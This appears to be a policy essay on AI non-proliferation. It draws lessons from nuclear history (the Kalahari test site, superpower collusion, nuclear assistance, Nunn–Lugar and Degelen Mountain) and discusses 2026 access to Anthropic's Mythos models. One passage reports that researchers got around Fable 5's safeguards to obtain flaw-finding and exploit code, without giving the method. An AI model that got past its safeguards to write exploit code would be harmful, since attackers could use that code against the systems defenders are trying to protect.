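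In the meetings of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, commercial competition hindered agreement more than the Cold War did. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, report that the Soviet Union regularly favoured strict rules and sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany and Japan did. The rules remained vulnerable to changes in great-power interests. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, because the United States wanted India as a partner.

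### The Kalahari test site

In 1977 the two superpowers had a chance to act together against South Africa, which had refused to sign the NPT and was enriching uranium by its own method. It had drilled two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert, with the cover story that it was looking for water. Soviet satellites photographed the site in early July.

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a message saying that South Africa was almost ready to test a nuclear bomb and asking for "energetic efforts" to stop it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to Britain's prime minister, as the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* recounts. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with Pretoria and hardly any means of pressing it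 directly. Western governments had both, as Brezhnev pointed out to Carter.

The Americans sought to verify the Soviet warning. *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, a draft reply by Deputy Secretary of State Christopher (1977), asked for the site's coordinates and size. American satellites had photographed the site on 4 July, but Bidgood and Potter could not establish when anyone had studied the pictures. By mid-August American analysts had confirmed the Soviet report, and Carter told Brezhnev so privately, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper article from that month.

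Within days, the United States and France put pressure on South Africa. The U.S. Department of State (1977) told the French foreign minister that, as South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, their two countries had an urgent responsibility to prevent a nuclear explosion. On 18 August the American ambassador warned South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, of the most serious consequences for relations, and France threatened to withhold fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. Botha demanded proof, and the Americans showed him photographs.

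Washington settled for promises from South Africa and would have welcomed an inspection but did not require one. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), it asked South Africa to affirm that it had no nuclear explosives and would not develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never conduct a test. When an adviser suggested finding out what the South Africans were actually doing, Carter wrote in the margin, "no—Assure no test." On 23 August he announced that South Africa had given the assurances.

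Bidgood and Potter call this successful cooperation, and it was if the aim was to prevent the test, which South Africa cancelled. Moscow had accepted some risk in sharing the tip, which may have endangered a Soviet spy in South Africa. The Soviet government was also making propaganda. Its news agency published the accusation two days after Brezhnev's message and then blamed NATO and Israel for helping South Africa, but the private diplomacy continued.

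The pressure failed to keep South Africa from the bomb. The government never meant to keep its promises and went on to build six weapons. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a history of the attempts to coerce South Africa, argues that the country's leaders believed the threats but did not believe that complying would end the punishment. The governments threatening them were also imposing sanctions over apartheid, so signing the NPT seemed likely to bring little relief. The episode convinced the leaders that they needed a deterrent, and they hid the programme better. Carter made this easier by settling for promises, although a tougher line might not have worked either. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* notes that American agencies judged at the time that they could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it.

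The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents to pass similar warnings. Brezhnev's warning was useful because the United States could check it with its own satellites and had some influence over the country concerned. A government warned that a gang is using a certain AI model might have no way to check the claim and no influence over the gang.

### Collusion and its rivals

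Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither explanation is complete without the other. Most countries will give up the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same, but a few will try to get it anyway, and the rest will follow unless somebody stops them. Stopping them is worthwhile for the superpowers only if there are few such determined states. For example, if a world without new nuclear powers were worth ten times the effort of holding back one determined state, it would be worthwhile to coerce up to ten states but not thirty.

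The United States and the Soviet Union had to enforce non-proliferation together, because if Washington cut off a client over its nuclear programme, Moscow could offer that client help and win an ally. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They think the superpowers came to want it after seeing how France and China, once they were developing their own weapons, behaved towards their patrons. Their evidence comes from the negotiations and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier statistical studies had not found.

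In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti questions both the superpowers' motive for cooperating and their consistency in opposing proliferation. He thinks they came to terms because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow feared a German bomb above all. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would bring the danger of world war. Moscow did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. Washington was just as selective, setting aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help.

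Collusion gave way in Nuti's cases when it conflicted with something either superpower wanted more, but this doesn't show that it was unimportant. The two governments consulted on proliferation every six months through much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, and continued to do so after the invasion of Afghanistan.

American protection may also help explain why most countries did not want the bomb enough to defy anyone. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit American persuasion and coercion of allies and adversaries with slowing proliferation, but argue that this policy is becoming less effective. Protection also reassured some allies less than Washington hoped. In 1968, Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, told the Americans that he could not rely on them for nuclear weapons if an enemy threatened Australia with nuclear attack.

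Domestic politics also mattered in Australia, which ratified the treaty only in 1973, after the Labor Party took office. West Germany signed after Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor. South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1989, mainly because its white rulers expected to lose power and did not want to leave a bomb to a black majority government. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whom the National Security Archive cites, thinks leaders' political survival may have influenced such decisions more than international rules did. The Norwegian analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard give more credit to the treaty's standard and inspections, and believe that without the treaty many more countries would have the bomb.

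These causes are very hard to separate because the same countries often had American protection, American pressure and a treaty obligation all at once. They are also more compatible than they look, since Coe and Vaynman's theory requires most states to comply willingly, and protection, domestic politics and norms are reasons they might. Superpower collusion then matters most for the few states that would not comply willingly.

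A joint effort to deny AI to terrorists and criminals cannot rely on such a willing majority. Denying it to third states is closer to the nuclear case, provided both suppliers want to hold those states back. In the same review forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, a question the theory leaves open.

### What made nuclear control feasible

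Nuclear control works as well as it does because a bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a typical uranium weapon needs around 90%. The isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1%, so separating them takes a specialized plant. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from the radioactive fuel. Reactors are hard to hide from satellites, and nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors find by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Small centrifuge plants are easier to conceal, which is one reason suppliers try to control centrifuge parts.

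The basic physics of the bomb spread long ago, but the non-proliferation regime survived because knowing how a bomb works does not provide the fissile material to build one. AI has several inputs, and some resemble fissile material more closely than others.

| | Difficulty of making it | Ease of copying | Visibility | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Very high | Cannot be copied | Often detectable | Several kilograms for every bomb |
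| Advanced AI chips | Very high, with few manufacturers | Cannot be copied | Large data centres are visible, single chips are not | Many to train a frontier model, far fewer to run one |
| Model weights | High at the frontier, falling afterwards | Almost free | Practically none | One copy serves any number of users |
| Research ideas | High for the discoverer | Almost free | Practically none | One explanation may be enough |

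Chips are the closest match to fissile material. They are physical objects, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments can try to count them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's objection that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium is therefore too broad when applied to training frontier models. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that manufacturers ship in enormous numbers, and customers can rent them from abroad. Toner's objection about falling costs also applies to chips, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

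Model weights are harder to contain than fissile material because they can be copied. A thief who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one, and the owner may notice the loss. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and whoever has the copy can supply a thousand others. Controls on weights therefore have to work before the first uncontrolled copy exists. Ideas are even harder to contain, because researchers take them from one employer to the next and others may discover them independently.

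Michael O'Hanlon, who replied to Chan in the Brookings exchange, argues that dangerous work with computers or in biological laboratories is harder to detect because it lacks the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. Governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. They can still try to control the physical steps of a biological attack, but pathogens, unlike plutonium, can multiply.

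The NPT's method of checking compliance would be hard to apply to AI. The IAEA inspects the countries that might receive a nuclear capability, which are limited in number and have agreed to inspections. Anyone with suitable hardware could receive a dangerous model, including criminal groups that will not agree to inspections. Most checks would have to take place where companies train, store and release models. This would require the United States and China to show each other some of what happens inside their own laboratories, which the NPT never required of the United States and the Soviet Union.

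## Sharing dangerous technology with allies and client states

Four of the five recognized nuclear powers helped another country's weapons programme before they joined the NPT, which forbids such help: the United States helped Britain, the Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel, and China helped Pakistan. Powers that oppose proliferation have often made exceptions for allies. Two rivals trying to keep dangerous AI from outsiders would face the same temptation. In 2026, the United States had to decide which of its allies could use an American model that finds software flaws better than nearly any human specialist.

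### Five nuclear transfers

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress cut off the exchange of weapons information with other countries. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower persuaded Congress to relax the law for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, the two governments exchanged weapon designs, and the United States supplied a reactor for a British submarine. An amendment the next year added nuclear materials and weapon parts. Washington wanted a stronger ally against the Soviet Union, and since Britain already had the bomb, helping it did not add to the number of nuclear powers.

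In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China, which had no nuclear weapons, a sample bomb and the plans for making one, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Mao Zedong's support within the communist movement. Soviet engineers also helped China start building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Khrushchev soon began to doubt the decision. Mao talked lightly about nuclear war and shelled islands held by Taiwan while Moscow was trying to negotiate a test ban with Washington. In 1959 Moscow refused to send the sample bomb, and in 1960 it called its experts home. China finished the plant without them and tested a uranium bomb in October 1964.

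France agreed in 1957 to help Israel build a reactor at Dimona, and French companies built an underground plant there to extract plutonium. The two countries shared an enemy in Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led the Arab states opposed to Israel and supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. The Kennedy administration tried to talk Israel out of building a bomb but had little leverage over France. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, dates the most sensitive French help to 1959–1965 and notes that Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967.

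In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design and, by A. Q. Khan's account, about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. China had fought a war with India in 1962, and a nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India preoccupied. Khan's network later sold Pakistani technology to other countries, a risk that China probably had not considered.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India an exemption that covered only civilian trade. In return India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, but it kept the other eight reactors closed. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an older contract allowed it. Several suppliers doubted this, but after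 the Indian exemption they were in a weak position to object.

### Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance

Many analysts assumed that states supplied nuclear weapons technology for money, even though it might one day be used to threaten them. In *Exporting the Bomb*, the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) uses a new data set of sensitive nuclear transfers to test this assumption and find out what leads states to make them. Sensitive transfers are state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that produce it, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Kroenig counts only transfers to states without nuclear weapons, so his theory doesn't cover the 1958 agreement with Britain.

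Kroenig starts from the idea that proliferation hurts strong states more than weak ones. A country that could invade its neighbour loses that option once the neighbour has a bomb, while a country that could never have invaded loses very little. From this he derives three conditions:

- The more powerful a state is relative to a possible recipient, the less likely it is to help.
- A state is more likely to help if the recipient's bomb would constrain an enemy they share.
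- A state that is vulnerable to pressure from a superpower is less likely to help, because superpowers can intervene almost anywhere and so lose most when nuclear weapons spread.

The data supported all three conditions, and he found that strategy explained the transfers better than economic need did. States that received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states above a certain level of industrial development, which could do more of the work themselves.

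French nuclear help to Israel fits Kroenig's theory well, because France shared an enemy with Israel and could resist American pressure. Chinese help to Pakistan also fits. Soviet help to China is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union had a long border with China and much to lose from a Chinese bomb. The theory accounts better for Moscow's decision to stop than for its decision to start. Sensitive transfers are also rare, so the statistics rest on a small number of decisions, and reclassifying a few doubtful cases could change the results.

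### Civilian assistance

Most nuclear cooperation is openly civilian. The American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. His paper *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers used them to strengthen allies and to court the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. It finds very little sign that concern about proliferation guided their choices. Some suppliers also wanted oil. The cases in his book *Atomic Assistance* include American help to Iran under the Shah, Soviet help to Libya, and exports to Iraq from France, Italy and Brazil.

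More controversially, Fuhrmann (2009) reports in *Spreading Temptation* that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He suggests this is because a country with trained people and working reactors has less left to do, so a weapons programme looks cheaper and more likely to succeed.

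A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so its ambition may explain both the agreement and the weapons programme. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), where four scholars respond to the article, Kroenig confines his own theory to sensitive assistance. A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civilian programmes give countries technical skill but argues that they also create political obstacles to a bomb. Foreign governments watch a country with reactors more closely, and the country has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on imported fuel.

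These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Civilian nuclear help makes a bomb easier to build, but it can also make the recipient dependent on the supplier, which makes building one politically riskier. The effect of the help therefore depends heavily on whether the supplier can see what the recipient is doing and cut off the supply. A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can, in principle, do both.

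### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

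In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. They included power, water and healthcare providers, and companies whose software many others rely on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. The newspaper also reported that Samsung and NATO had joined (9to5Mac, 2026).

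No Chinese institution took part. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Anthropic chose the partners after discussions with the US government and others, and its selection looked much like a list of American allies and partners.

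Speed was the main argument for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The project was an attempt to use that time, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. A hospital remains exposed until it installs a patch, and the published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

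### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

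The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, gave the same results in its tests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the report, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China. The order restrained only one supplier, so it did very little to reduce the harm from outsiders.

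The legal basis was doubtful too. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer exports anything, since the user never sees the model's weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

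The US order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The order also cut off Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from the newest American model for defending against hackers. Days later, officials from those four countries and the United States jointly warned that AI was about to make hackers far more capable and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026).

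The US government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government, and in mid-July only approved American users had it.

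### Allied access since July

The episode left European governments uneasy about depending on Washington. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes allies demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. Smaller states have even less influence over American decisions, although Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that such countries are stronger when they work together.

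Even Britain's position was insecure. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's testing is the closest AI parallel to the 1958 agreement, since it has included OpenAI's strongest models with their cyber safeguards switched off. But the 1958 agreement is a treaty, whereas Washington can withdraw its consent to AI testing at will.

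Anthropic has meanwhile widened access through its own vetting. In November, it offered Fable 5.2 to all users and invited organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As of December 2026, allied access appears to depend on such company programmes and on case-by-case decisions by the US government, with no general agreement among the allies on who should have which models.

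### Defence of allies or proliferation?

Sharing a dangerous capability with 15 friendly countries is hard to reconcile with jointly denying it to others. Washington sees Glasswing as a way to protect hospitals and power grids, but Beijing could easily see it as the United States arming a bloc. A model that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and Stanciuc reports that American agencies were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. China cannot tell whether an allied intelligence service is doing the same.

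If China responded by giving its own partners similar help, each side could cite the other's behaviour to justify its own, as China could after the Indian exemption. Under Kroenig's theory, the United States has more to lose than China when distant states gain the means to hurt an intervening power, because it can intervene in more places. China might therefore accept that spread more readily, especially if it constrained the United States. But hacking tools deter an invasion much less than a nuclear bomb does, so the incentive to share them for this purpose is probably weaker.

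The two great powers could agree that each may give allies hosted access to AI models but not the weights. This would use the same distinction between custody and transfer that got the NPT negotiators past their quarrel over American bombs in West Germany. Glasswing partners, for example, can use Mythos, but Anthropic controls the weights and can close an account. Hosted access can also be withdrawn quickly. Foreign users lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas China kept the Lanzhou plant when the Soviet experts left.

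Such a rule would be useful but would not fully contain the capability. German crews needed American permission each time they used American bombs, while a Glasswing partner uses the model every day and keeps its knowledge of any flaws it finds. Distillation could copy some of the capability into another model, and each new partner gives intruders another way in. Suppose each partner had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach that year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The real risk is unknown, and Anthropic sets security requirements for partners, but adding partners to protect more organizations makes it harder to keep the model out of the wrong hands.

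Refusing to share also has risks. Allies run the same software as the United States and often share networks with it, so criminals who break into one may reach the other. Allies that cannot count on access will also try to build their own models, as Britain built its own atomic bomb after 1946. A few more independent suppliers would make joint denial harder than a few hundred supervised accounts would, because each supplier would have to agree to the same restrictions.

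China also benefits when Glasswing partners fix software used worldwide, although this doesn't protect the Chinese software that none of them examines. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes giving some major Chinese firms access to the model in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests themselves and limit the firms' use of it, while allies would face fewer restrictions. The essay also suggests that whichever country first passes a defined capability threshold should give others time to strengthen their defences.

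The proposal would make sharing an inducement that can bring a reluctant rival into joint efforts to deny the technology to others. Anthropic's engineers would also learn a good deal about weaknesses in Chinese systems, which Beijing might find unacceptable. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo's judgement that Chinese access is "politically radioactive", and they would keep it off the agenda of the US–China talks. More modestly, each government could tell the other about serious flaws that its companies find in widely used software, once a patch is ready. That would protect Chinese hospitals as well as allied ones without giving anyone in China access to the model.

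## US–Russian nuclear security work, 1991–2022

After 1991 the United States spent billions of dollars helping Russia, a former enemy, guard its nuclear weapons, because it feared thieves and terrorists more than a better-protected Russian arsenal. American and Russian experts secured warheads, turned bomb uranium into reactor fuel and buried plutonium under concrete in Kazakhstan. From 2012 Russia withdrew from one programme after another, and by 2022 very little of this cooperation was left.

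### The danger after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The strict central control that Soviet security had depended on was gone, and the new governments were short of money to pay the people who guarded the weapons or knew how to build them.

The uranium and plutonium used to make weapons were at least as worrying as the finished weapons. Laura Holgate, who led American work on the later summits, explains why in a chapter of Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). A state usually wants a small, reliable bomb that is safe to handle, but terrorists could make do with a large, crude one delivered by truck. They almost certainly can't produce the uranium or plutonium for it, so the best defence is to keep them from getting any.

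### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In November 1991 the US Congress passed a law drafted by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to pay for dismantling and securing Soviet weapons. An agreement with Russia followed in 1992, and the two governments renewed it in 1999 and 2006. The figures below come from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), the final count by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran much of the Pentagon's part of this work.

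| | In the former Soviet Union, about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 |

The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. But much of the work listed in the table was ordinary disarmament. Terrorists were never likely to launch a missile from a silo, and Russia had already agreed to give up many of its missiles under arms control treaties.

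Other work aimed more directly at preventing theft. By DTRA's account, the programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and made more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or to dismantlement plants. It also gave civilian work to over 22,000 former weapons scientists, whose knowledge could not be physically secured. The US Energy Department had its own programme for nuclear materials and warheads, and its nuclear security agency, NNSA (2007), counted hundreds of secured sites.

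The United States paid for most of this work. DefenceTalk, citing the Boston Globe, puts American spending on protecting Russian bomb material at about $2 billion. Other rich countries joined later. In 2002 the G8, a group of seven large industrial democracies and Russia, promised up to $20 billion over ten years for work against weapons of mass destruction, half of it from the United States, according to NTI's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program*.

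Russian experts contributed technical skill as well as access to their sites. In the 1990s they discovered that American software for tracking nuclear material could drop some of it from the records, a finding that helped both countries. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, describes the discovery in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. He judges that by 2015 Russian nuclear security was dramatically better than in the 1990s, although nobody can count the thefts the work prevented.

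### The uranium purchase

The two countries dealt with the largest quantity of bomb material through trade. In February 1993 Russia agreed to take 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, dilute it with much less enriched uranium, and sell it as fuel for American power stations over 20 years. Anyone who stole the fuel would need an enrichment plant to turn it back into bomb material.

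The programme was worth $8 billion and produced more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). Each tonne of weapons uranium therefore became about 28 tonnes of fuel and brought in about $16 million. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then Russia had diluted enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads, and the fuel had supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for 15 years.

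Both sides made or saved money, and neither had to call the arrangement aid. Thomas (2013) notes in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* that transparency measures also covered American facilities until the fuel had left them. In the game from the first section, a payment could persuade a reluctant power to restrict a dangerous capability. Here the payment also bought something the payer needed.

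### Degelen Mountain

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, 209 of them in tunnels under Degelen Mountain. A full nuclear explosion scatters plutonium through tons of rock, where it is very hard to recover. But some bombs failed, and other experiments used ordinary explosives to study plutonium without a large nuclear blast. Both left plutonium that a thief could collect. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) reconstructs the 17-year, $150 million operation to secure it.

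An earlier American project had sealed 181 tunnels and 13 shafts at the site, which are the 194 in the table above. It was meant to prevent further nuclear tests, so it met its target in full even though the plutonium stayed inside. Local people looking for copper cable and steel rails then dug back in, and by 2003 they had broken into more than 70% of the tunnels.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the site in April 1998. He expected to see a few people pulling up cables, but found miles of trenches dug by heavy machinery and no guards. He estimated that the site might contain 200 kg of plutonium, enough for at least a dozen bombs, but only the Russians knew where on the site it was.

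That July, Hecker showed his photographs of the trenches to Radi Ilkaev, director of a Russian weapons laboratory. Ilkaev had said that Russia would never return to the site because it feared Kazakhstan would demand an expensive clean-up. After seeing the photographs, he introduced Hecker to two scientists who knew about the experiments. In June 1999 Hecker, Ilkaev and a Kazakh colleague, Kairat Kadyrzhanov, signed an agreement for field studies. The United States would pay, Russia would provide information and experts, and Kazakhstan would do the fieldwork.

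The next problem was how to find the plutonium without revealing its exact mix of isotopes, which was secret for Russia's weapons plutonium. The spectrometers that could confirm the presence of plutonium could also measure the mix. The laboratories agreed that the Americans could look at a reading just long enough to see that plutonium was there, but then had to erase the reading and bury any samples.

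Russia also released information in stages. Crews first covered shallow bore holes with a concrete dome. Russia then disclosed the location of three more experiments, as a test of whether the Americans would use the work for spying. The experiments were in steel chambers in a bunker, which crews filled with cement and sand. After the three countries had secured another three chambers inside the mountain, Russia revealed the rest in April 2005. About 100 kg of recoverable plutonium remained, along with weapon components that could have helped someone build a relatively sophisticated bomb. Russian reports listed about 16 sites by code name and ranked them by risk. In 2007 Russian specialists recovered components from two of the most dangerous sites for return to Russia, while the third set stayed in its tunnel under concrete.

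This caution protected Russian secrets but left the plutonium exposed for longer. American delays added to the risk. Work on the dome stopped in 2001 while a new US administration reviewed the programme and an agreement with Kazakhstan awaited renewal. Scavengers could tell from the unfinished dome where to dig, and they broke into some of the holes. Russian scientists had surveyed the holes beforehand, and a second survey showed that no plutonium was missing.

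Russian fears of espionage had some basis. American intelligence analysts studied satellite images of the work, guessed what the crews were doing and checked their guesses against the trip reports of Byron Ristvet, who managed the project for the Pentagon. The analysts hoped to get better at interpreting images of underground digging in Iran, China and North Korea. Ristvet says he was never tempted to spy.

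The three governments also kept the plutonium out of the IAEA's records. As a member of the NPT, Kazakhstan had to declare it, but Russia feared that an inventory would expose the isotope mix, and the Americans feared delays and leaks. Kazakhstan would have been embarrassed to admit that it had undeclared plutonium. Official documents therefore called the material "nuclear waste". A senior IAEA official who learned of the work informally thought the approach reasonable, but it meant that the United States and Russia, the NPT's main drafters, had helped another member avoid its duty to declare the plutonium.

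The false label also made it harder to send the plutonium to secure storage in Russia, because Russian law prohibited importing such waste. Moscow was reluctant to take it anyway. Most of the plutonium will stay in Kazakhstan, where somebody will have to guard it for a very long time.

Scientists who trusted one another started the project, but it sped up only after the three presidents agreed in 2010 to finish within two years. With more American money, four crews worked at once and through the winter, and they finished in October 2012. Harrell and Hoffman found no evidence that scavengers had taken any plutonium, though a Kazakh survey soon discovered five more contaminated areas nearby.

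### Joint leadership

By the mid-2000s Russia was richer, and the two governments began to present themselves as partners in protecting other countries. In July 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, with their countries as co-chairs. Thirteen countries, including China, attended the first meeting that October and adopted eight principles, which included guarding nuclear material and denying terrorists money and shelter. Other countries could join by endorsing the principles, if both co-chairs agreed. Membership eventually reached 90, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*.

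The Global Initiative mainly ran exercises and workshops. In 2008 Kazakhstan and eight other states practised responding to a simulated terrorist seizure of a nuclear facility near Almaty. In 2012 Russia hosted an exercise on detecting nuclear material, and in 2015 the Netherlands staged a mock trial to practise presenting nuclear evidence in court. Working groups developed guidance on detection, emergency response and nuclear forensics (tracing seized material to its source). The training was useful, but it exposed no secrets and required no country to accept inspections. It is also hard to tell how much it improved security.

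To speed up this work, President Barack Obama set a goal in April 2009 of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit, which 47 countries attended. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders brought national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and reported at the next summit on what they had done. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". In one, Russia, the United States and Kazakhstan promised to continue the work at Semipalatinsk.

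The summits are difficult to judge by the number of pledges. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 over the four meetings, an average of 18 per country. The White House (2016) counted just over 260 at the first three and reported that countries had carried out more than three-quarters of them. The larger total probably counts a joint pledge once for each country that signed it. Both totals give a promise to hold a training course the same weight as a promise to give up bomb material.

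The amount of material removed is a better measure. Between 2010 and early 2014, the United States helped remove, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 2,400 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from other countries, according to the White House (2014). That is enough for nearly a hundred bombs at roughly 25 kg each. At least eight countries gave up their entire stocks during the summit years. By 2018 only 22 countries had weapons-usable material, down from more than 50 at the peak, but this decline began long before the first summit.

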